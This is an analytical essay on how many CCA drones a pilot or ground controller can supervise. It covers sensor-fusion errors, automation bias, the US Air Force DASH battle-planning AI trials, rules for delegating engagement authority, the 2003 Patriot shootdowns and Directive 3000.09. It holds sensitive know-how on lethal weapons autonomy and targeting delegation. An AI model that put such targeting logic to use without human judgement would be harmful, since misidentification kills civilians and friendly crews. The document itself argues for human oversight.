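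The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during repeated network failures, when the commander was trying to get orders through to a much smaller swarm of 30 simulated vehicles. The number of robots was clearly not the main problem. An enemy would try to cause this kind of trouble for a CCA commander by jamming links and shooting down aircraft.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so the team estimated visual workload using average values from a model of one person supervising one drone. Watching a swarm is mostly visual work, so the true total may have been higher. But stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made their physical workload look greater than it was.

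Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. Other team members swapped batteries, watched for accidents, looked after the network and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the DARPA programme that divided the work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives, and a separate operator turned them into orders for the swarm. An air force that copied the ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles without counting these people would badly underestimate how many staff it needed.

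The commanders did best when they named a task and let the software choose the robots. Both said that picking individual vehicles added to their workload, and one felt "red lined" when doing it continuously. This is good evidence for task-based guidance, but a CCA has to keep flying, while a ground robot that ran out of orders could wait where it was. The robots also identified targets by reading printed tags, whereas a CCA's commander has to judge radar contacts that may be deceptive.

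Dividing the work between two people also seemed to help. In the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles, the two commanders each took half of the team's area. The commander whose workload the team measured never reached overload, although the other felt busier than usual because they had to coordinate. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams later described the research as a first step, not a final solution.

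### Three to eight CCA per pilot

Proposals for CCA range from three to eight for each crewed fighter, compared with two in the Air Force's 2023 planning assumption. The fan-out formula can be turned round to show what these ratios demand of the aircraft:

NT needed = number of CCA × IT ÷ share of attention available − IT

The table keeps the interaction time at 20 seconds and the limit on busy time at 70%. A ground controller can spend all of that 70% on CCA, while a pilot who needs 50% for flying has 20% left.

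| CCA per commander | Time each must manage alone, with a ground controller | Time each must manage alone, with a fighter pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 66 seconds | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 4 | 94 seconds | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| 8 | 3 minutes 29 seconds | 13 minutes |

A CCA patrolling an empty sector could plausibly go thirteen minutes without the pilot's attention. In a raid, a cruise missile would fly 195 kilometres in that time, and the CCA would have to find, chase and perhaps attack it on its own. If the pilot commanded eight CCA as two groups of four, each group would have to operate alone for only three minutes, but the pilot would have to trust the software to detect when one member of a group was doing something wrong.

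ATACM provides some support for three CCA per pilot. None of these experiments tested a pilot flying a fighter while commanding four to eight drones. The helicopter pilots directed seven, but they weren't flying, and the DARPA commanders had no other task. A ratio of eight to one for a lone fighter pilot is therefore a guess, at least for air defence.

How quickly a person can approve targets may matter more than the number of CCA they command. If a person has to approve every target, and each approval takes 20 seconds, a pilot with 20% of their attention available can approve one target every 100 seconds, whether they have two CCA or eight. A full-time ground controller can approve one about every 29 seconds. If 60 drones arrive over an hour, the controller can keep up but the pilot cannot. If they arrive within ten minutes, neither can keep up.

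### What to measure before buying

Laboratory results are weak evidence of how people will perform in combat. The F-18 sessions lasted five minutes and the ATACM fights no more than ten, and nobody taking part could die or shoot down an airliner. Real commanders will be tired and frightened, and some of the information they see will be false. An enemy can also learn how many decisions a commander makes in a minute and send targets faster than that.

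Experiments with ground robots may be especially misleading. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch for hazards around a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. The researchers reported higher workload and poorer awareness with the drone, where danger could also come from above or below. The drone scenario also had more possible hazard positions, 14 compared with eight, so height was not the only difference.

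The number of aircraft will also change during a battle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if the number had been at the lower level all along. The effect was modest, and the task was much simpler than commanding a CCA. But the result suggests that an overloaded pilot who hands over one of four CCA may not feel the full benefit immediately. Pilots should probably hand over aircraft before they are in difficulty.

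A planner should first measure how long a pilot takes to identify an unknown contact and make a sound decision about it while flying the fighter. That time limits how many targets the pilot can approve, however many CCA they command. A simulator with one CCA is enough for the first tests. The contacts should include airliners and friendly aircraft, or pilots will learn to approve everything quickly. The slowest decisions matter more than the average, because other CCA will have to wait while the pilot makes them.

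The next step is to measure how long the CCA can manage alone during a raid, with jamming and the software the air force intends to use. The air force should do this before it tests the pilot with more and more CCA, starting from none and adding one at a time, to find the number at which the pilot misses attackers, misidentifies them or flies badly. It should set its limit by these mistakes, though workload ratings can help explain them. Better displays or decision aids may raise the limit, and the air force can repeat the test when it has them.

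Until those results exist, two CCA is a sensible maximum for a lone pilot in air defence, and even that depends on each CCA managing about three minutes alone. Ground controllers should also start with two. This lower limit for controllers is fairly cheap. If eight CCA are on patrol around the clock and each controller's post needs five people to fill it, the air force needs ten people at four CCA per controller and 20 at two. At $150,000 each, the ten extra controllers would cost $1.5 million a year, about 7% of the price of one $23 million CCA.

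## Deciding what sensor data and advice reach the commander

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the service has connected its aircraft. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Cropsey expects software to gather readings from every available sensor, interpret them, and pass the result to whoever makes the lethal decisions. He wants those decisions to be "largely intuitive", and cited the mobile phone as a device that is very complex inside but simple to use.

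A pilot looking at a simplified display may get no hint that a symbol on it is wrong, whereas someone who opens the wrong app on a phone notices at once and goes back. Simplifying the display also removes information, so the air force has to decide what can be left out.

### How a detection becomes a symbol

Suppose a fighter and two CCA are on patrol when something appears to the north. The figures in this example are invented, but real fusion software does similar arithmetic.

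Each aircraft first drops its weakest radar returns, most of which are noise or birds. A small drone may reflect no more energy than a bird, so a setting that removes birds can also remove the drone. The pilot then sees an empty sector, which looks the same as one that a CCA has searched properly and found clear.

The software next has to work out which of the remaining reports describe the same object. The reports arrive at different times, and a target flying at 250 metres a second moves 500 metres in two seconds, so the software estimates where each target would be at one common moment. Say the first CCA has a typical error of 300 metres and the second 400 metres. If both see the same aircraft, the typical gap between their reports is:

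√(300² + 400²) = 500 metres

The two reports are 900 metres apart, which is 1.8 times the typical gap between reports of the same aircraft. Software that matches reports within three times that gap will treat them as one aircraft, even if there are two. A limit of 1.5 times would keep them separate, but it would also split a single aircraft into two about 13% of the time.

Fusion then combines the matched reports into one position, giving more weight to the more accurate CCA. Here the first gets 64% of the weight and the second 36%. If there is only one aircraft, the typical error falls to 240 metres, which is better than either CCA could do alone. If there are two, the symbol sits in empty space, 324 metres from one and 576 metres from the other. Fusion also hides the 900-metre disagreement between the reports, which was the best clue to the mistake, and the display would show the false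 position as more accurate than either of the true ones.

Estimating identity works in a similar way. The software starts with the odds that any contact in the area is hostile and updates them with each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if hostile ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose one contact in 20 is hostile, and a certain radar signal is nine times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. One reading of that signal raises the chance that the contact is hostile from 5% to 32%. Further readings raise it more only if they are independent. Networked aircraft relay each other's tracks, so three reports may all come from a single reading by one CCA.

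| Reports of the signal | Chance of hostile if independent | True chance if all repeat one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 32% |

Software that counts copies of one sensor reading as separate evidence will tell the pilot that a contact is almost certainly hostile when the odds are two to one against. Labelling each reading with the sensor that made it prevents this, but only if every relay passes the label on. The result also depends on how likely the software assumes a contact is to be hostile before any reports arrive. Near a busy airline route, where perhaps one contact in 1,000 is hostile, three independent reports would put the probability that a contact is hostile at 42% instead of 97%. Someone on the ground chooses that starting figure, and the pilot may never see it.

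The software then ranks the contacts, because a pilot can't look at all of them. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a search-and-rescue simulator. When a drone detected a person with high confidence, it stopped and alerted the operator. When its confidence was lower, it took a closer look, and dropped the detection if its confidence was still too low.

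Showing operators fewer detections can help them find more targets. Barr and colleagues simulated missions using the recorded behaviour of eight operators, and tried raising and lowering the confidence that the drones required before sending an alert. Raising it led to the most targets being found for five of the operators, and leaving it unchanged was best for the other three. Lowering it was never best, probably because the extra alerts took up time that the operators needed for better ones. Leaving out detections is riskier in air defence, because a missile missing from the pilot's list is still approaching. A battle manager on the ground has more screen space than a pilot and could keep watching the contacts that the pilot's list leaves out.

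The pilot sees the contact as a red symbol at a single point. The display doesn't show the dropped returns, the matching limit or the starting odds, and a contact at 81% may look the same as one at 97%.

### Keys, touchscreens and voice

Most work on interfaces for commanding CCA has concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens, according to Trevithick. For *The Next Generation Cockpit*, Weigand and Embacher analysed 11 interviews they conducted with pilots and weapons officers from aircraft such as the Eurofighter and Tornado about the crewed fighter that Europe plans to fly with drones. The crews tended to prefer physical keys to touchscreens, because they can find keys without looking and feel them when pressed. They thought touchscreens could make some commands quicker, but expected trouble using them with gloves and in hard turns.

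The crews split almost evenly over voice commands. Supporters said that pilots already work by radio and that speaking leaves their eyes free. Opponents thought speech recognition too unreliable, especially under high acceleration. Some liked the speed of eye tracking, but others worried that a stray glance would trigger a command.

These answers suggest using different controls for different orders. A physical key suits an order to stop, which has to work the first time. A touchscreen suits planning on the way to the patrol area. Voice suits orders that do little harm if the CCA mishears them, as long as it reads them back.

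Manufacturers have also tried to reach the pilot through other senses. In a mock cockpit that Collins Aerospace showed in 2022, the seat vibrated on the side from which a missile was coming (Task & Purpose, *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*). In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a helmet display intended to turn pilots into one-person command centres (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*). A helmet display spares the pilot from looking down, but it puts more symbols over the view outside. The crews whom Weigand and Embacher interviewed had similar worries, and one complained of displays designed for "great ideas" instead of for pilots.

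### How much to show, and when

A display can stay quiet until something needs attention. This distracts the pilot least, but the pilot has to trust that no alert means no problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in aviation and similar monitoring work tend to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. A continuous display gives them a chance to notice these problems themselves, but it always takes some of their attention.

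Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a compromise with the help of several fighter pilots, which they describe in *Mission management in human autonomy teams*. It arranges the information about a drone mission in levels, from its purpose down to its details, and displays the level the pilot needs at that moment. On an air defence patrol, the top level might show that the northern sector is covered, the next which CCA is covering it, and the lowest that aircraft's height, fuel and radar setting. Nearly all the crews Weigand and Embacher heard from feared having too much information, yet some wanted most of it to be visible somewhere. The DLR design could satisfy both wishes, but it is still a concept, and its value in a raid will depend on how quickly a pilot can get from the top level to the detail that matters.

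Alerts also compete for operators' attention. In an early version of their simulator, Barr and colleagues put alerts from the drones in one tab and advice from the software in another. Operators felt pressed to respond to the drone alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put everything in a single list, with a different colour for each source.

Designers also have to decide whether the amount of help should change with the pilot's workload. The interviewed crews liked the idea, and accepted workload, the phase of flight or an emergency as reasons for the display to change. But almost all objected to using measurements of the pilot's body to trigger changes. One said that this would destroy the pilot's situation awareness "in a second". Their caution seems justified, because stress distorted the heart-rate estimates of workload in DARPA's swarm trials. Software could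 instead count the decisions waiting for the pilot, the missiles in the air and the radio calls in the last minute. The crews also wanted to be able to override any change and to know why it had happened. Urgent items should stay in the same place when the display changes, so that the pilot doesn't have to search for them at the busiest moment.

Designers must also decide whether the display shows how uncertain an identification is. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) review earlier experiments in *Beyond Recommendations* and report that showing a system's confidence has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on it. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 contacts marked "80% hostile" are hostile. The double-counting in the earlier example would break that calibration, and the pilot would trust the false 97% more because it came with a number.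 A short note on the evidence, such as "Three reports, one sensor, 12 seconds old", may be safer than a percentage alone. It is quick to read and tells the pilot why a second look is worthwhile.

### Machine-made battle plans

Software can go further and advise the commander what to do. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each ran for about two weeks in Las Vegas on unclassified systems. Programmers watched battle managers at work, wrote tools to help them, and compared results with and without the tools. The battle managers worked at consoles, where they could give a plan far more attention than a fighter pilot can.

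The first experiment, in April, brought together American and Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Four companies and one military team wrote software to work out which actions against a given object were permissible, possible and desirable, ExecutiveGov reported. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster without adding mistakes.

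In the second, during the summer, seven teams wrote tools to match weapons to targets. People working in the usual way produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude said not all the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the right kind of sensor for certain weather.

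The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more favorable account. It said that the software was about as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the people also produced unworkable plans.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is too many for anyone to check. Even at ten seconds each, checking 300 would take 50 minutes, three times as long as people needed to write three plans themselves. If the tools produced only ten plans and a person spent a minute checking each, the tools' speed advantage per plan would fall from 400 times to about five. That would still be very useful, but it depends on how fast people can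 check the plans, and subtle errors take the longest to find.

In the third experiment, in September, both the tools and people had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

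This comparison favours the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. The participants had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, people and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text for it. The 48% therefore measures how people performed under stress on unfamiliar problems, and an experienced air defence crew doing its own job would probably do better.

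The Air Force did not name the companies. Its announcement also does not give a validity figure for the other tools, the number of plans behind either percentage, or the judges' criteria for a valid plan. Without the other tools' results, readers cannot tell whether 97% was typical or a lucky outlier. The software had made errors involving weather in the second experiment, but the simulation in the third could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the programmers had fixed that kind of error.

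Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the steps. Tools from different companies identified and categorised objects, matched weapons to them and then wrote plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One battle manager said a task that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour now took about ten minutes.

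Chaining tools also compounds their errors. If each of the three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 91% of the time. Mistakes at the start are the worst. If the first tool labels an airliner as a bomber, the others may choose a suitable missile and write a valid plan for shooting it down. The Air Force was still analysing the May results when DefenseScoop reported them. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a further experiment in July 2026, Henley praises the tools' speed but gives no error rates.

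### Seven and a half drones

Advice about managing the drones is less dangerous than advice about targets, and it may help more. Barr and colleagues expanded a small number of recorded missions into about 1,000 simulated ones and used them to train an advising program. During a search, the program predicted how each possible action would affect the rest of the mission and showed the operator the three best. It might suggest checking a drone that had stopped moving, or changing the confidence threshold at which the drones raised an alert.

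Operators with six simulated drones found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area with this advice than without it. Their workload hardly changed, at 57.5 out of 100 with the advice and 58.9 without. Much of the benefit probably came from reminding them of settings they tended to neglect. They changed those settings 6.75 times per mission with the advice and 2.25 times without.

Afterwards, the operators said they could manage 7.54 drones on average with the program, compared with 6.83 without it. These figures are opinions about fan-out, which the study didn't measure because everyone directed six drones throughout. The difference is only 0.7 of a drone, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers tested solely for an increase. The 20% gain in targets also depends on that one-sided test, although the result for the area searched is much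 stronger. Most participants were technology workers or computer science students, none had to fly an aircraft, and nothing was trying to shoot their drones down. The results are enough to make advice on housekeeping worth testing, but an air force shouldn't give each pilot another CCA because of them.

### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or do nothing because no alarm has sounded. One explanation is that people who are given a recommendation start from it and look for reasons to accept it, instead of working from the facts towards a decision.

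Zhang and colleagues studied this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose where to land after a problem such as a technical failure or a medical emergency. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once the emergency had begun. Another marked possible difficulties at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but made no recommendations. A third did both, and a fourth offered no AI help.

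Continuous hints helped the pilots reason forwards and consider things the software did not know. Pilots decided faster when they had both the hints and the recommendations, presumably because they already knew the situation when the recommendations appeared. The benefit was fragile, though, because some things disrupted the forward reasoning. Choosing an airport also takes longer than most air defence decisions, but the principle should carry over to a patrol. A pilot who has seen for ten minutes that one CCA's radar is unreliable is better able to question a target it reports.

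How common automation bias would be among fighter pilots is uncertain. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and several of the studies that found the bias used online workers who had little reason to be careful. Military training may also reduce the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and found them less prone to misplaced trust than similar members of the public. However, the cadets were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, and they were not under fire.

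Checking advice takes effort that a busy pilot in combat may not be able to spare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If a pilot can accept a target with one press but needs four to reject it, some bad targets will get through because of the extra presses. Better software may not help either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate. Users get little practice at catching mistakes when a tool is right 97% of the time.

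People can also be too suspicious of their systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training pilots simply to distrust their displays would make such errors more likely.

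Zhang and colleagues report that having the software explain its advice, the most obvious remedy, has had mixed results and can lead even experts to trust a system blindly. Making people decide before they see the advice works better, but users dislike getting no help when they most need it, and in a raid the delay could be fatal. This method suits slower tasks, such as identifying a lone aircraft among airliners.

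Zhang and colleagues describe a tumour-finding tool that may be a better model for the cockpit. It directs pathologists to suspicious parts of an image without offering a diagnosis. Its designers made it very sensitive, so the areas it leaves out are probably healthy. A CCA could similarly direct the pilot to a contact and show the radar and camera evidence before proposing an identity. This would take a few seconds longer than showing a red symbol, but the delay would be worthwhile whenever the contact might be a friendly or civilian aircraft.

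### Choosing from a menu

Ohlund wants software to give commanders a high-quality "menu of decisions", Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Whoever writes the menu makes part of the decision, because a pilot shown only three ways to attack a contact chooses only how to attack. A menu for air defence should therefore always include waiting and taking a closer look, and the pilot should be able to reject every option as easily as accept one.

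The pilot also needs time to compare the options. Reviewing three plans at 20 seconds each takes a minute, which may be more than a pilot has in a raid. The Collins mock-up offered a shortcut by proposing a solution that the pilot could either accept by pressing "execute" or override. But a pilot with only five seconds can't mentally back up the system's judgement, which the company's own representative, a former F-15 pilot, said pilots would still have to do.

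One partial solution is to let pilots decide earlier. The DLR design lets them enter their preferences into the planning software. Before take-off, a pilot could rank the tanker above an empty hangar and specify what evidence the software must have before it proposes an attack. A pilot who quickly accepted a proposal in the air would then be applying a judgement made earlier, with time to think. This works only while the raid resembles what the pilot expected. The crews Weigand and Embacher interviewed thought that people still handle unfamiliar situations better than machines, and wanted to make those decisions themselves.

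An air force can test whether its pilots are still judging the software's proposals by mixing bad proposals with good ones in a simulator. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 970 are correct and 30 are wrong. If a pilot approves 99% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones, the pilot stops three mistakes and approves 27, while about ten real attackers escape. Such a pilot is in the loop but adds very little judgement. The air force should then give the pilot fewer proposals, or more time and evidence for each, and repeat the test. A second confirmation button would probably add a step without improving the pilot's judgement.

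## Setting what an aircraft may do without asking

A pilot who receives more proposals than they can judge needs CCA that send fewer. The air force has to settle before take-off which decisions a CCA may make alone. The most serious decisions are about engagement authority, the right to order or permit the use of a weapon against a target. But a patrol involves many smaller decisions, and delegating those saves the pilot a lot of time at little risk.

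### From holding formation to firing

The table lists the main decisions on an air defence patrol, with a cautious starting rule for each.

| Decision | What a mistake could cost | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Holding formation and avoiding collisions | An aircraft | The CCA decides |
| Choosing route, height and speed | Fuel, or a border violation | The CCA decides within a set area |
| Pointing sensors and dividing up the search | A gap in the search | The CCA decides and reports gaps |
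| Switching on radar or jamming | The patrol's position | The CCA decides if the commander has allowed it |
| Closing in on a contact to identify it | An uncovered sector | The CCA goes unless the commander objects |
| Declaring a contact hostile | An airliner or a friendly aircraft | A person decides, after seeing the evidence |
| Choosing the weapon and the moment to fire | A wasted missile | The CCA decides once a person has chosen the target |
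| Firing | Lives | A person approves the shot, or approves the engagement in advance |

Declaring a contact hostile is nearly as serious as firing. If software labels contacts hostile and a pilot picks targets from that list, the pilot still approves every shot, but the software has made the judgement most likely to kill the wrong people. A CCA should, however, always be free to break off an attack without asking, because a person can order another attack but can't undo a hit.

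A commander who gives permission in advance can attach limits to it. An order might allow a CCA to attack anything flying below 500 metres towards the coast at more than 200 metres a second, but only for the next 15 minutes, inside a box of sea 30 kilometres by 20, and with at most four missiles. The CCA would have to ask if its sensors gave conflicting readings or a known friendly aircraft came within 10 kilometres, and stop if the commander told it to.

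Each limit guards against a different mistake. The box keeps the CCA away from airline routes. The height limit is needed because speed alone doesn't distinguish an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres a second, from many cruise missiles. The time limit is needed because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could be 225 kilometres away when the permission starts and inside the box before it ends. The missile limit caps the damage if everything else fails. With two shots per target, a CCA whose software is completely wrong can attack only two aircraft.

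French aircrew favoured this sort of bounded delegation in a study of weapons that can still take orders after release. Coulomb, Donnot and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Management and Supervision Critical Tasks for a Multi-Effector Automated System*, asked 17 fighter pilots and four weapon system officers to imagine directing a group of such weapons on a 15-minute flight towards enemy air defences. The crews rated the mental effort they would need to respond to each of eight events, such as a target moving or a new threat appearing, at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the system gave them only cues. At the next, it worked in parallel with them and warned them of errors. With delegation, the system did the task using settings they supplied and acted once they authorised it. With full automation, it did everything.

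Delegation saved the most effort overall. It saved significantly more than parallel checking in five of the eight tasks, including redirecting the weapons and deciding whether to attack again. Full automation improved on delegation in only two tasks, and the paper is inconsistent about which two. Some crews explained that a system acting alone would be harder to check and understand, while they would still be responsible for the weapons. Automation also saved less effort when the task was simply to supervise the group under threat.

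The crews rated work they had only imagined, and MBDA, the missile manufacturer that helped fund the research, is developing weapons of this kind. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what experienced crews would accept than of how much effort the weapons would save them.

### How long a commander has to decide

The time available for a decision depends mainly on how far away a sensor detects the threat and how fast the threat flies:

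decision time = detection distance ÷ speed − identification time − interceptor flight time

Suppose radar first detects a threat 40 kilometres from an air base, which is about as far as a radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a cruise missile flying 30 metres above flat ground. A propeller drone at 50 metres a second would arrive in 800 seconds, a cruise missile at 250 metres a second in 160, and a weapon at 1,000 metres a second in 40. If the sensors need 20 seconds to identify the threat and an interceptor needs another 20 to reach it, the commander has 760 seconds to decide about the drone, 120 about the cruise missile, and none about the fastest weapon.

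The commander would have less time than these figures suggest, because they assume the interceptor hits the threat only as it reaches the base. Stopping it 10 kilometres short would take away another 200 seconds for the drone and 40 for the cruise missile. Allowing for a second shot might take 30 more, leaving the commander 50 seconds to decide about a single cruise missile.

Large numbers also reduce the time available. Twenty propeller drones arriving together leave one person 40 seconds for each, the same as for a single weapon travelling at 1,000 metres a second. The drones are still much easier to deal with, because sensors can identify several at once and interceptors can fly at the same time. This leaves the person 38 seconds to decide about each drone, but no time to decide about the fast weapon, because identification and missile flight take all 40 seconds.

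| Attack first detected at 40 km | Time until arrival | Left for decisions | Per target, for one person | Workable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One propeller drone | 800 s | 760 s | 760 s | Approve each shot |
| 20 propeller drones | 800 s | 760 s | 38 s | A controller approves each shot; a pilot approves groups |
| One cruise missile | 160 s | 120 s | 120 s | Approve each shot |
| 20 cruise missiles | 160 s | 120 s | 6 s | Approve the raid as a group, and check doubtful contacts |
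| One weapon at 1,000 m/s | 40 s | None | None | Approve in advance |

The person's other work matters too. If a sound decision takes 20 seconds, a ground controller who is busy no more than 70% of the time can manage 20 drones, with about 27 seconds for each. A fighter pilot who can spare 20% of their attention would have less than eight seconds for each of the same 20 drones.

Detecting the threat earlier is the most direct way to give people more time. If a CCA on forward patrol detected the 20 cruise missiles at 80 kilometres, the commander would have 280 seconds to decide instead of 120. Identification and missile flight take the same 40 seconds at either distance, so all of the extra time goes to the decision. An air force can therefore make more room for human judgement by spending on sensors as well as on staff.

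### Approval, veto and permission in advance

Having the supervisor approve each shot is best whenever there is time, which includes most peacetime incidents and many slow raids. A veto doesn't give the supervisor more time. With 20 cruise missiles incoming, they still have six seconds to check each one, and the CCA fires if they haven't finished. A veto works better when most contacts need no checking. If the software marks three of the 20 as doubtful and holds fire on those until the supervisor decides, the supervisor has 40 seconds for each. Nobody checks the other 17, so this arrangement depends on how reliably the software flags contacts it may have misidentified.

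A commander can also make one decision for a whole raid. Twenty tracks coming in low from the sea, through airspace closed to airliners, may justify a single order to attack all of them, and two minutes is long enough to make that decision. This is much safer than approving attacks on a kind of target. Permission to attack "anything low and fast" for ten minutes also covers aircraft the commander has not yet seen, including a friendly jet returning with a broken radio. For a weapon flying at 1,000 metres a second, the commander has to approve the kind of target in advance, but no airliner flies at that speed.

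### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board. A Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects. In automatic mode, it also fires unless the crew stops it. In its other mode, the crew gives the order to fire but relies on the same classification. In both modes, the crew is there largely to catch the computer's mistakes.

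On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the rules for this classification were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The battery sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably lost power.

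The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system, and had given them little practice spotting false alarms.

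On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, injuring nobody.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile coming towards it. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, an officer told the unit to bring its launchers from standby to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

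The supervisors on 2 April had a veto but didn't realise they needed to use it. Supervisors of CCA could make the same mistake if the order to prepare a weapon also fired it in some modes. Preparing and firing should be separate orders in every mode, and the display should always show what the aircraft will do if the supervisor does nothing.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado gave the order to fire themselves, so their case was closer to approval than to a veto. They had 60 seconds to decide, three times as long as the calculations above allow. But they had no evidence from outside the Patriot itself, such as word from a controller who knew that a Tornado was due. A pilot who can see only a CCA's own classification of a target would be in much the same position, however much time they had to decide.

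Patriot's automation did the job it was designed for. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with at least eight successes against the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. The board still wanted operators to be more involved and to have more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot many chances to make a mistake. There were two shootdowns, or about one in 20,000 flights. At that rate, a trial of 500 flights would have had roughly a 2% chance of revealing the problem.

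### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately flexible standard. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

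The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. When the current version came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. But the directive does require a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator.

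Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a human selects each target or specific group of targets (a human "in the loop"). A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator supervises it (a human "on the loop").

In air defence, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the meaning of "specific group". The term covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. A commander who orders a CCA to attack 20 drones on the screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the commander tells the same CCA to attack any Shahed that appears in the next ten minutes, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

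Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now be told of any waiver.

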